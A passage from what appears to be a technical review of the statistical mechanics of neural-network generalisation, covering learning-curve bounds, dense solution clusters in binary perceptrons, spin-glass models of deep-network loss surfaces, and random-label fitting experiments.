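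Haussler and colleagues traced part of the looseness to one step in the usual argument, which bounds the chance that some bad student survives by adding up the survival probabilities of all students with an error above ε. The standard proof gives each of them the survival probability of a student with an error of exactly ε, which overstates the probability for worse students. Haussler and colleagues used each student's true error instead. Their theorem bounds the error using two curves, the entropy s(ε) and the penalty −α ln(1 − ε). Let ε* be the largest error at which the curves cross. As N grows at a fixed load, the probability that any interpolating student has an error above ε* by more than a fixed amount goes to zero.

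For binary students, the shell argument can be much tighter than the standard counting bound. The counting bound limits the error to about 0.69/α, or 0.46 at a load of α = 1.5, where the shell argument proves that the error is zero. With 10,000 weights, the smallest non-zero error is about 0.006. Guaranteeing an error below this takes about a million examples with the counting bound and fewer than 15,000 with the shell theorem.

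The method also predicts learning curves that don't resemble any power law. When the entropy curve has several humps, the error falls in several separate drops. A small hump in the shadow of a larger one at a higher error produces no drop of its own, because the examples that remove the larger group of functions have already removed the smaller one. Haussler and colleagues proved that such shapes are not artefacts of the bound. For nearly any entropy curve, they constructed a class of functions whose worst surviving member has an error that follows almost the same learning curve as the bound.

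Their theorem has two serious limits. It requires knowing the input distribution, because the entropy of each error shell depends on it, and it covers only finite classes. For the spherical perceptron, the sum runs over infinitely many students and diverges. They discuss replacing the class with a finite net of representative students, fine enough that every student has a representative nearby. A finer net contains a better representative of the rule but also more wrong candidates, so the choice of fineness has to balance the two.

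Haussler, Kearns, Manfred Opper, Robert Schapire and colleagues bounded the error of a randomly chosen interpolating solution without a replica calculation, using the information that each example supplies. Let x be the fraction of surviving students that label the next example correctly. A random survivor is wrong with probability 1 − x, and the example removes a fraction 1 − x of the survivors and so supplies −ln x units of information. Since 1 − x is never larger than −ln x, the sum of these error probabilities over successive examples is at most the total information. For binary weights that total is at most N ln 2, so the average error over the first αN examples is at most 0.69/α, if the teacher comes from the same uniform distribution as the students. This bound is weaker than the replica curve, but it holds for every distribution of inputs.

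Haussler and colleagues report that Vapnik suggested another explanation for the loose bounds. He conjectured that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients for training, reaches only a limited part of the function space, so the effective dimension is much smaller than the VC dimension. On that view, the success of trained networks depends on the training algorithm and not on what most solutions are like.

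### Noise in training, and training that gets stuck

A real training process may tolerate some errors on the training set, as the Gibbs distribution does at any temperature T above zero. Averaged over one random example, a student with error ε then keeps the fraction 1 − ε(1 − exp(−1/T)) of its weight. At high temperature this is close to exp(−ε/T), and the typical error maximises

s(ε) − (α/T) ε

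In the high-temperature limit, load and temperature enter only through their ratio, so a student trained at twice the temperature needs twice as many examples to reach the same test error. Each example has so little influence that its particular value doesn't matter, and the annealed and quenched results agree.

For a network with continuous weights and a smooth loss that vanishes at the teacher, the equipartition theorem gives each weight an average energy of T/2. The N weights together have energy NT/2, so the average loss on each of the αN examples is T/(2α). Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), found the same inverse dependence on the number of examples for smooth networks in general.

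In the high-temperature limit, the error of a student perceptron with binary weights jumps from about 0.30 to zero when α/T reaches about 1.70. The high-error state remains a local maximum until α/T is about 2.08, so between these two values a student can get stuck there.

At α/T = 1.9 with 1,000 weights, the students with an error near 0.26 have a total probability about exp(58) times smaller than that of the teacher alone. The Gibbs distribution therefore puts practically all of its probability on the teacher, so its typical state is a perfect student. Training that changes one weight at a time from a random start reaches the poor students first. To reach the teacher, it must then pass through students with an error near 0.12, whose total probability is about exp(18) times smaller than that of the poor students. The waiting time grows in proportion to this factor, which is about exp(178)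 with 10,000 weights, so the state that training reaches is a poor student.

The three physicists tested such predictions in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991) by simulating two perceptrons with discrete weights, using Monte Carlo methods, which sample weight settings by random moves. The approximate theory was quantitatively accurate at high temperature and qualitatively correct at low temperature. The perceptron that outputs +1 or −1 jumped to perfect generalisation at every temperature. The perceptron with a linear output jumped from a poor to a good state only at low temperature, after which its error decayed exponentially towards zero.

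At low temperature, the wrong students lie in many separate valleys instead of one broad group. Each valley has few training errors, and training settles into whichever one it reaches. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that this spin-glass state coexists with perfect generalisation for intermediate numbers of examples. It is metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time although it is not the most probable state. In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017), Martin and Mahoney reused for deep networks the map of good and bad regions, which has load on one axis and temperature on the other.

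### Rules that the student cannot learn

The results so far assume that the student can represent the teacher exactly. When it cannot, or when the labels contain noise, no student predicts every label correctly, and the relevant students are those that make the fewest errors on the sample. The survival factor (1 − ε)^P no longer applies, because a student with higher test error may by chance make fewer errors on the sample than the best student.

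Haussler and colleagues bounded the chance that a worse student makes no more errors than the best student on P training examples. The bound depends on how often the two students disagree. Suppose that the best student has an error of 0.1 and a rival has 0.2. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the minimum possible, the best student is right on all of those inputs, and the chance is at most 0.9^P. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, the rival is right on a third of those, and the bound weakens to about 0.983^P. Ruling out the rival with the same confidence then takes about six times as many examples.

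In one example, the teacher has all its weights at +1, while the students must have at least a certain share of theirs at −1. Once the best possible error exceeds 0.01224, the upper bound on the error declines smoothly instead of dropping suddenly. By the formula for binary students, an error of that size corresponds to only about four wrong weights in 10,000. In another example, noise corrupts the inputs before the teacher labels them. There the sudden drop disappears when the best possible error exceeds 0.01969, which corresponds to noise with a variance of only about 0.4% of the inputs' own. The actual error could still fall sharply where the upper bound does not, but reaching perfect generalisation in one jump appears to be a special property of noise-free rules that students can match exactly.

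For the noisy-input example, Haussler and colleagues also compared how fast four versions of the bound approach the best possible error at high load. The versions differ in whether they count students separately at each error and in whether they calculate how often students disagree or assume a worst-case value.

| | One count for all students | Students sorted by error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case disagreement | α^(−1/2) | (ln α)/α |
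| Calculated disagreement | α^(−2/3) | ((ln α)/α)² |

The first entry is the worst-case rate. Ignoring constant factors, it equals 0.1 at a load of 100, while the last entry equals about 0.002.

The annealed and high-temperature theories generally fail for unlearnable rules, so Seung and colleagues needed the replica calculation for these rules. It showed that test error does not always rise with temperature. A student trained at a lower temperature fits the examples more closely, but it may do so by fitting chance features of the sample, and then tolerating some training errors lowers the test error.

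They also found that for some unlearnable rules the spin glass is the equilibrium state, whereas in the binary example above it was metastable and perfect generalisation was more probable. Many different students then do about equally well on the training set, high barriers separate them, and there is no dominant good state for longer training to find.

### The objection that the data are idealised

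In these models, a student perceptron learns to imitate a teacher perceptron on random inputs. Real inputs have structure, and the rule behind them rarely belongs to the student's class. Crude models of magnets often predict collective behaviour well, and physicists hoped that simple models of learning would too. The results on noise cast some doubt on that hope. If a fraction of a percent of input noise can remove a transition from the bound, the shape of a learning curve depends on at least some details of the setup.

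An example from Haussler and colleagues shows that the speed of learning depends as much on the rule as on the inputs. Each student is a list of yes-or-no features and answers yes when all the features on its list are present, and the inputs are uniformly random. If the correct answer is always yes, every example eliminates about half of the remaining features. For 1,000 features, about ten examples are then enough to leave only the right student, whereas the VC bound is of order 1,000. If the correct answer is always no, the same students improve slowly on the same inputs, following a power law. The perceptron's learning curve, by contrast, is the same for every teacher.

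Haussler and colleagues called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive", because nobody can calculate the entropy curve for a practical problem without knowing the distribution of its inputs. The experimental support for it was indirect. Researchers had fitted the learning curves of networks trained with backpropagation with various formulas, including exponentials, and the sudden drops and fast declines of the physicists' curves resemble these. The success of the early handwritten-digit networks is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the typical spherical student at low load is close to guessing. A theory of typical solutions can account for that success only if the network's architecture or the structure of real data makes good solutions far more common than they are on the sphere.

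## 1989 to 2016: isolated solutions and rare dense clusters in binary networks

The theory of typical solutions describes a trained network only if training reaches typical solutions. Krauth and Mézard's 1989 calculation gave physicists reason to doubt that training could do so in the binary perceptron. The calculation suggested that typical solutions are frozen, meaning that each has no others near it, and a search that changes a few weights at a time has little chance of finding such a solution. Yet from the mid-2000s several algorithms quickly found solutions in networks with up to a million weights.

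### Why typical solutions are isolated

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, studied how close other solutions lie to a typical solution for random labels. They drew one solution uniformly at random, counted the others that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights, and averaged the logarithm of this count with the replica method. At every load above zero, they found a minimum distance, proportional to the number of weights, within which there are no other solutions. This distance is small at low loads and grows with the load.

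Isolation arises because every weight affects the score of every example. If the inputs are +1 or −1, flipping one weight moves each score by 2/√N, up for some examples and down for others. With 1,000 weights and a load of 0.4, one flip misclassifies about a dozen of the 400 examples on average. The chance that a given flip misclassifies none is about one in 200,000, and only 1,000 single flips are possible.

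Changing more weights at once offers more combinations, but too few to make a nearby solution likely. For small d, the number of ways to change dN weights grows roughly as exp(N d ln(1/d)), while the chance that all the examples are still classified correctly falls as exp(−cαN√d), where c is a positive number of order one. Because √d is then much larger than d ln(1/d), the expected number of solutions at that distance is exponentially small.

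Huang and Kabashima concluded that learning with binary weights is hard because the solutions are isolated. Weight settings that make a few errors vastly outnumber the solutions and trap a local search, which has no chain of neighbouring solutions to follow out. Huang and Kabashima expected the same difficulty to affect message-passing algorithms in large networks.

### Algorithms that succeed anyway

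Finding binary weights that fit a set of examples is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Random instances had also seemed hard. In *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses*, Braunstein and Zecchina noted that the fast methods then known could store only a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of N, although solutions exist for up to 0.833N.

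Braunstein and Zecchina's own method starts from belief propagation, a version of the cavity method that runs on a single data set. The algorithm repeatedly passes messages between weights and examples to estimate, for each weight, the fraction of all solutions in which it is +1. These fractions do not give a solution, because they average over solutions that are far apart. Braunstein and Zecchina therefore added a reinforcement term, which pushes each weight further in the direction it already leans until all the weights settle on one configuration. The running time grew roughly as N² log N, little more than the time needed to read the data.

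Baldassi (2007), in *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses*, reduced this method to a rule, later known as SBPI, that is simple enough for a biological synapse. It processes one example at a time and gives each binary weight a few hidden states, which record how hard the weight is to change. When the perceptron only barely classifies an example correctly, SBPI keeps the weights at their current values and makes them harder to change.

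Baldassi and Braunstein (2015), in *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks*, tested Max-Sum, a related message-passing method, on networks of 1,001 to 32,001 weights. As the load rose, the method needed weaker reinforcement and therefore more steps, and they estimated that it fails at a load of 0.755 ± 0.004. They quote a limit of about 0.74 for reinforced belief propagation, from simulations with up to a million weights. In networks of 1,001 weights trained on a teacher's labels, Max-Sum failed at loads between about 1.1 and 1.5 and found the teacher at higher loads.

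### Counting solutions by their neighbours

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, proposed that these algorithms find solutions that the uniform count cannot detect. They gave each solution w a weight that depends on M(w, d), the number of other solutions that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights. The free energy of the re-weighted solutions is

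F(d, y) = −⟨ln Σ M(w, d)^y⟩ / (N y)

where the sum runs over all interpolating solutions and the brackets denote an average over data sets.

The parameter y sets how strongly the sum favours solutions with many neighbours. At y = 0, every term equals one, which gives the uniform count. At y = 1, each solution counts in proportion to its number of neighbours, and as y increases, the solutions with the most neighbours come to dominate the sum. Suppose that, at some distance, exp(200) solutions have exp(10) neighbours each and exp(50) solutions have exp(60) each. At y = 2, the two groups have total weights of exp(220) and exp(170), so the first group dominates. At y = 4, the totals are exp(240) and exp(290), so a typical draw comes from the second group. In physical terms, y acts as an inverse temperature and −ln M as an energy.

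Two entropies follow from F. The local entropy is the average logarithm of the number of neighbours, per weight:

S_I = ⟨ln M(w, d)⟩ / N = −∂(yF)/∂y

The external entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions that the weighting selects, again per weight:

S_E = −y (F + S_I)

The local entropy of an isolated typical solution is not positive at small d, while that of a dense cluster is positive all the way down to d = 0.

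The external entropy S_E limits how large y can be. Raising y selects fewer and more crowded solutions, but their number cannot fall below one, so S_E cannot be negative. Baldassi and colleagues computed F with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry, and obtained 13 coupled equations. Above a value y*, these equations gave a negative S_E. For each load and distance, the researchers therefore set y to y*, the largest value at which the calculation is consistent.

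### Dense clusters and where they appear to break up

For random labels at every load below 0.833, the calculation predicts solutions with positive local entropy at all small distances. Close to the centre of such a cluster, the local entropy nearly equals its value with no examples, so almost every weight setting there fits the data. The centres are extremely rare. At a load of 0.4, the perceptron has about exp(0.4N) solutions, but the number of centres grows more slowly than any exponential in N. At large distances from a centre, the local entropy equals the entropy of the uniform count, because isolated solutions dominate there.

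This result depends on fixing the distance. Baldassi and colleagues report that the standard calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking, which also favours large groups of solutions, does not reveal the dense regions.

The clusters seem to change at a load of about 0.77, which Baldassi and colleagues call α_U. Below this load, local entropy varies monotonically with distance. At 0.78 it is non-monotonic over a range of distances, and at 0.79 the curve has a gap. Within the affected range, the neighbours of a centre resemble one another more than they resemble the centre. At the edges of the range the two similarities are equal, so any of the exponentially many neighbours could serve as a centre. This conflicts with the calculation's assumption that centres are much rarer than their neighbours.

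Baldassi and colleagues speculated that the densest regions belong to one huge connected structure below α_U and break into separate, hard-to-find pieces above it. With a teacher, the same change occurs at a load of about 1.1, below the load of about 1.25 at which the teacher becomes the only solution.

In *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision*, Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016) compared such thresholds with the performance of algorithms and repeated the analysis for weights with several allowed values. Typical solutions were isolated in every case they examined, but dense clusters also existed. The table uses their figures and takes Max-Sum's limits from Baldassi and Braunstein.

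| Problem | Clusters appear to break up | Highest load reached by a tested algorithm | End of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights ±1, random labels | 0.76–0.77 | about 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Weights 0 or 1, random labels | 0.54 | slightly above 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Weights ±1, teacher | 1.1 | about 1.1 | 1.25 (only the teacher remains) |

In the teacher case the algorithms also succeed again above 1.5, where the teacher is the only solution.

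The match suggests that the break-up of the clusters stops the algorithms, but none of this is a proof. The calculation relies on the replica method, and replica symmetry fails when y is large. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, allowed one step of symmetry breaking and took y to infinity. The external entropy was much closer to zero but still negative at all loads and distances, so their solution is still an approximation.

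The threshold is inferred from the point at which the equations stop giving sensible results. The 2016 study could not find the broken-up clusters numerically in large networks, and it left open whether they exist or are an artefact of the replica method. Zecchina and Perrupato's 2026 review still presents the breaking up of clusters at α_U, and the resulting difficulty for algorithms, as conjectures. Mathematicians began to prove results about the isolation and clustering of solutions only in 2021.

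### Checking where the algorithms end up

The numerical evidence is more direct, because one can run an algorithm and examine the surroundings of the solution it returns. Baldassi and colleagues first did this using SBPI on random labels at a load of 0.4. With 1,001 weights, they took random walks from its solution, changing one weight at a time and stepping only onto other solutions. A walk from an isolated solution could not travel far, but these walks reached distances proportional to N, and the estimated number of solutions at such distances grew exponentially with N.

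The walk misses any solution that single changes cannot reach, so they also used belief propagation to estimate the local entropy around SBPI's solutions in networks of 10,001 weights. The estimates lay far from the prediction for a typical solution and a little below the theoretical curve for the best possible centre. Some shortfall is expected, because the curve uses the best centre for each distance separately, whereas the algorithm returns a single solution.

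A test with a teacher, at a load of 0.5 and with 1,001 weights, checked whether belief propagation correctly measures the entropy around a solution. The teacher should be as isolated as a typical solution. Belief propagation gave the entropy predicted for a typical solution around the teacher, and a much higher one around SBPI's solution. The discrepancy therefore comes from the solution SBPI finds, not from an error in belief propagation.

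These experiments cover a few moderate loads and mostly one algorithm. They do not explain why a rule that never calculates a local entropy leads to a region dense with solutions. A plausible explanation is that a search is much more likely to run into a large connected region than into isolated points, even if there are far more of the points. But no one derived SBPI's preference for dense regions from its update rule in this work.

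### Searching for crowded regions on purpose

If crowded regions are easy to reach, an algorithm that seeks them should outperform one that only reduces errors. The follow-up by Baldassi and colleagues tested this with a method called Entropy-driven Monte Carlo, which changes one weight at a time and accepts a change if it raises the local entropy, as estimated by belief propagation. The current weights need not be a solution, but the theory predicts that the point with the highest local entropy at small distances is almost certainly one, because so many solutions surround it.

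They compared the entropy-driven search with simulated annealing, which minimises the number of errors at a slowly falling temperature. At a load of 0.3, on networks of 201 to 1,601 weights, the number of steps needed grew exponentially with N for simulated annealing and as N^1.23 for the entropy-driven search. At 1,601 weights, the fitted curves give about seven billion steps for simulated annealing and about 5,000 for the entropy-driven search, although each entropy-driven step takes much more computation. The entropy-driven search solved every instance they gave it, whereas simulated annealing solved none with 401 weights at a load of 0.6, even at the slowest cooling rate they tried.

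Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, avoided estimating the entropy. When y is a whole number, M(w, d)^y counts the ways to choose y solutions that all lie at distance d from w. One can therefore run y copies of the network on the same data, with an added attraction towards a common centre. The copies can settle close together only where solutions are dense, so isolated solutions no longer dominate by outnumbering the others.

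With three coupled copies of the network at a load of 0.3, the number of steps grew as about N^1.7, where N is the number of weights. Without the attraction between copies, it grew exponentially. At 6,401 weights, the uncoupled copies solved none of the problems in a reasonable time, and extrapolation suggests they would have needed about three billion steps, compared with about 400,000 for the coupled copies. Only the attraction differed between the two versions, which is good evidence that dense clustering makes the solutions accessible. Coupling copies also works with gradient descent, and for continuous weights the counterpart of a dense cluster is a flat region of the loss.

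### Test error inside and outside the clusters

Using labels from a teacher, which are needed to compare test errors, Baldassi and colleagues found that the centres of dense clusters generally have a much lower test error than typical solutions. In networks with 10,001 weights, the test error of SBPI's solutions, averaged over 100 data sets at each load, closely followed the theoretical curve for the centres.

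The advantage is limited. At a load of 1, the replica equations for binary weights give a typical test error of about 0.31. A majority vote among all the solutions, the best possible predictor here, still has an error of about 0.23. The centres and SBPI's solutions lie between these two values. Choosing a better solution therefore removes only part of the error, and most of the rest comes from the shortage of examples.

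The vote may also explain why the centres do better. Unlike on the sphere, the average of binary solutions is not an allowed setting of the weights. But a setting surrounded by many solutions can represent a whole region of them, so it approximates the vote better than an isolated solution does.

However, a solution can have a low test error without having many neighbours. The teacher has a test error of zero but, according to the same analysis, is isolated and otherwise indistinguishable from a typical solution. At loads below 1.245, no algorithm could identify the teacher from the training data, because exponentially many other solutions fit the data equally well.

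Baldassi and colleagues also trained multi-layer networks with binary weights on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They used a multi-layer version of another simple rule, CP+R. The smallest network that fitted all the training images had about 165,000 weights, or 0.36 training images per weight, and misclassified about 2.4% of the test images. A network with about eight million weights misclassified 1.25%, so the extra weights did not cause over-fitting.

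They then started from a solution that CP+R had found and took a random walk through other solutions. As the walk moved away, the test error rose and the density of solutions fell. This pattern matches the theory on data with real structure. It is weaker evidence than the perceptron results, because a walk that starts inside a cluster does not sample all solutions uniformly, and no one has calculated the typical solution for this network.

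For the binary perceptron with a teacher, at loads below 1.245 and with all solutions counted equally, these results contradict the claim that over-fitting is atypical. Nearly every solution is isolated and generalises worse than the solutions that algorithms find, while the better solutions in dense clusters are exponentially rare. A typical solution at a load of 1 has an error of 0.31, against 0.5 for guessing, so it is over-fitted only relative to what the same data allow. Training succeeds in this model because algorithms tend to find atypical solutions, so a theory that assumes a uniform draw from all solutions predicts too high a test error.

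## 2014 to 2019: the spin-glass picture applied to deep networks

Physicists could calculate the properties of a binary perceptron's solutions because it has a single layer. By 2014, image-recognition networks had many layers and millions of weights, and nobody could do the same for them. Researchers had noticed that large networks trained from different random starting points ended with similar test errors, which suggested that it hardly mattered which minimum of the loss they reached. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this by arguing that the loss of a deep network resembles the energy of a spin glass.

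### From paths to spins

The network in their argument consists of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each input number reaches the output along many paths, one for every way of choosing a unit in each hidden layer. A path multiplies the input by the weights along it, and it contributes only if all its units are active. The output is therefore

Y = q Σ X A w₁ w₂ … w_H

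where the sum runs over all paths, X is the input at the start of the path, A is 1 for an active path and 0 otherwise, H is the number of layers of weights, and q is a constant. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 250,000 paths but only 7,550 weights.

To reach a solvable model, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that every path has its own independent, normally distributed input. In the example, this replaces 100 input numbers with 250,000. They also assumed that all paths are active with the same probability, regardless of the input. Two further assumptions concern the weights: most are redundant, and the remaining distinct values are spread so evenly over the network that every ordered product of H of them occurs about equally often. Finally, they fixed the sum of the squared weights. Up to constants, the loss then becomes

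L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) … w(i_H)

where each index runs from 1 to Λ. This is the energy of the spherical spin glass with H-spin interactions. Its size Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths, so the network with 7,550 weights corresponds to a spin glass with only 63 variables.

Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had already counted the critical points of this energy, the points where its slope is zero in every direction. Their count gives every critical point equal weight, whatever its test error. It doesn't depend on load, because the reduced formula describes the loss on a single random input and doesn't include the number of examples.

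For H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, the average number of critical points is about exp(347) to leading order. Nearly all of them are saddles, from which the energy still falls in many directions. About exp(13), or half a million, are local minima, and their energies lie between −1,657 and −1,633. A random point has an energy of around zero, give or take about 32. All the minima are therefore within about 1.5% of the lowest possible energy, and a descent that avoids stopping at saddles ends almost as low as it could. Moving from one minimum to a deeper one requires climbing a barrier that grows in proportion to Λ, which takes an exponentially long time.

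Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends in this band and that the minima there have similar, low test errors. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths on handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. As the number of hidden units rose from 25 to 500, the test losses varied less, even after rescaling, and poor results became rarer. For networks of up to 100 hidden units, they checked the curvature at the end of training and found either minima or saddles with only about 1% of directions leading downwards.

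These experiments support the claim that large networks reach similar losses, but many landscapes other than a spin glass would produce the same result. The correlation between training loss and test loss across the 1,000 networks fell from 0.76 at 25 hidden units to 0.41 at 500. Choromanska and colleagues took this as a sign that searching for the global minimum is of little use and may lead to over-fitting. But the fall is weak evidence for over-fitting, because the training losses of the wider networks also varied less, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

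### What the assumptions removed

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, noted that the correct labels do not appear in the reduced formula. A network therefore has the same theoretical landscape whether its training labels are true or random. The formula also omits the nonlinearity of the units. The assumption about inputs implies that no two paths share an input, and the assumption about paths implies that the image does not affect which units are active. Choromanska and colleagues had called their assumptions possibly unrealistic, and in 2015 they posed removing them as an open problem.

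Kawaguchi solved part of the problem using only two of the assumptions, namely that all paths are active with the same probability and that their activity is independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this activity turns the network into a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by each weight matrix in turn. Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum of such a network's squared loss is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

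A network with one weight per layer illustrates this landscape. With two layers and a target of 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and it has a saddle at the origin, where it curves downwards in one direction. With three layers the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and its slope and curvature at the origin are zero in every direction. Gradient descent that starts close to such a point moves away very slowly. Kawaguchi showed that these flat saddles can occur only in networks with more than one hidden layer.

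The spin glass has exponentially many minima at different heights, whereas Kawaguchi's network has only global minima. The band of minima therefore seems to come from the assumptions that Kawaguchi dropped, although the two analyses also used different loss functions. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) nevertheless extended the spin-glass mapping to networks with shortcut connections between layers. In their review, Huang and Deng still describe the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical architectures.

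### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment soon made clear that a theory whose landscape does not depend on the labels cannot explain why networks generalise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on the same images with random labels, keeping the architecture, training algorithm and settings the same. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so they expected training to fail or slow down substantially.

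The networks fitted the random labels. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, without any technique to limit over-fitting.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
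| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Inception has 33 weights for every training image, a load of about 0.03 images per weight. Training took longer on random labels than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of random labels but classified only 0.1% of the test images correctly. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been replaced with random noise.

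The experiment undercut the bounds on test error that treat alike all the functions a network can represent. One common bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The bound on test error is the training error plus a term that grows with this complexity. A network that fits random labels has a complexity close to 1, so the bound permits any test error. The VC bound fails for the same reason, since it must also hold for the functions that memorise.

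Zhang and colleagues extended this objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function can change when one training example is replaced. Uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same for true and random labels. But the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels, so no bound based only on uniform stability can explain the difference.

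Explicit restrictions on the network did not explain the good results either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2P + d weights can fit any labels on P different inputs with d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and places the threshold of one ReLU unit just before each point. Each unit affects only its own point and those after it, so the output weights can be set one at a time along the line to fit each label. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights are enough to fit any labels, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

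Fitting random labels proves that over-fitted solutions exist and that SGD can reach them when the labels require them, but it does not show what share of the solutions for the true labels they make up. The experiment therefore defeats any guarantee that covers every interpolating solution, including the shell theorem of Haussler and colleagues, which bounds the error of the worst one, but it does not affect predictions for the typical solution.

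Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm determines which solution a model reaches among those that fit the training data. For a linear model with more weights than examples, SGD started from zero converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector). On the MNIST digits, a kernel method that finds such a solution misclassified only 1.2% of the test images. But the norm did not predict the test error. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm from 220 to 390 and halved the test error.

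### Load and temperature as control parameters

Martin and Mahoney replied in 2017 that the statistical mechanics of the 1980s and 1990s already contained an explanation of why networks easily fit noisy data and why most ways of limiting over-fitting fail to prevent this. The one exception was early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. In a linear model, a strong enough penalty on the weights can always prevent over-fitting, though at worst the model then fits the data badly. Martin and Mahoney saw no reason to expect such a control in a nonlinear network.

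They treated a deep network as a black box with two control parameters. One is an effective load,

α = (m − m_rand) / N

where m is the number of training examples, m_rand is the number with randomised labels and N is the effective capacity of the trained network. Randomised labels carry no information about the rule, so they reduce the numerator. The network can still fit all m examples, so its capacity hardly changes. If 10% of the labels are random, the effective load falls by 10%.

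Martin and Mahoney argue that the capacity of a realistic network grows in proportion to m, because the network can fit random labels for the whole training set. The load is then the fraction of clean labels multiplied by an unknown constant. Unlike the ratio of examples to weights, it need not change when weights are added to the network.

The other parameter is an effective temperature, which represents the noise in SGD. A lower learning rate reduces this noise, and in practice the learning rate falls during training. Martin and Mahoney therefore assumed that the temperature decreases with the number of training steps, so early stopping leaves the network at a higher temperature.

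The physics of simpler models suggests that a line divides the plane defined by the two parameters into two regions. A typical solution generalises in one region, while in the other it fits the training data but has a high test error. The test error changes gradually within each region and jumps at the line.

Suppose a fully trained network has an effective load of 1 on clean data, and the critical load at its temperature is 0.8 (these numbers are invented). The network generalises well because its load is above the critical value. Randomising 30% of the labels lowers the load to 0.7, below the critical value. The network still reaches zero training error, but it memorises the data and its test error jumps. Stopping the training earlier raises the temperature. If the critical load at the higher temperature is 0.6, the network generalises well again, although it no longer fits every training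 example.

The jump comes from the same competition between entropy and training error that makes the binary perceptron's generalisation error drop abruptly to zero, whereas the spherical perceptron's decreases smoothly.

Martin and Mahoney cite three other models whose learning curves drop suddenly: a two-layer network that takes the majority vote of its hidden units, one that multiplies the outputs of its hidden units, and a single-layer perceptron whose output changes sign three times as the weighted sum increases. The sudden drop disappears for some settings of these models.

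### Which predictions had numbers

Only the solvable models give quantitative predictions. For deep networks, Martin and Mahoney drew a schematic diagram and explicitly left quantitative work for later. The table compares the solvable models with deep networks, using the perceptron results from the 1989 to 1996 calculations.

| Prediction | Solvable perceptrons | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test error falls gradually with load | About 0.625/α for the spherical student at high load | Direction only |
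| Test error jumps at a critical load | 1.245 for the binary student, from an error of about a quarter to zero | A critical load should exist, with no value given |
| Temperature shifts the critical load | The jump comes at α/T ≈ 1.70 for the binary student at high temperature | Direction only, with no formula linking training steps to temperature |
| Label noise lowers the load | No counterpart, since these students learn from clean labels | A formula, but with an unmeasured capacity N |

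Even the direction of the temperature effect is uncertain. Early stopping helps only if the critical load falls as the temperature rises. In the high-temperature limit of the binary perceptron, the critical load rises in proportion to the temperature, so longer training would help instead. Martin and Mahoney's diagram also includes a path on which more training steps restore good generalisation. Seung and colleagues found that tolerating some training errors can help when the student cannot represent the rule, which gives some support to the early-stopping path. But the simple models that Martin and Mahoney work through all have clean, learnable rules. Because the diagram allows both directions, it is hard to refute without measuring where a particular network lies on it.

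The experiment they wanted to explain gives mixed support. Zhang and colleagues randomised between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the test error rose steadily with the fraction of random labels, without a jump. A finite network would smooth out a sharp transition, so this does not rule one out, but it is not evidence for one either. With true labels, early stopping did not help on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet without other regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%.

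To connect the simple models to deep networks, Martin and Mahoney relied on the histograms of Choromanska and colleagues. They argued that the histograms are consistent with a weaker assumption than a full spin glass, namely that few weight settings have a loss just above the minimum. From this and related evidence, they conjectured that every deep network has a diagram with a phase in which generalisation breaks down. However, the jump depends on how many weight settings exist at each test error, and the histograms show only the losses that 1,000 training runs reached.

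### Ageing in networks and in glasses

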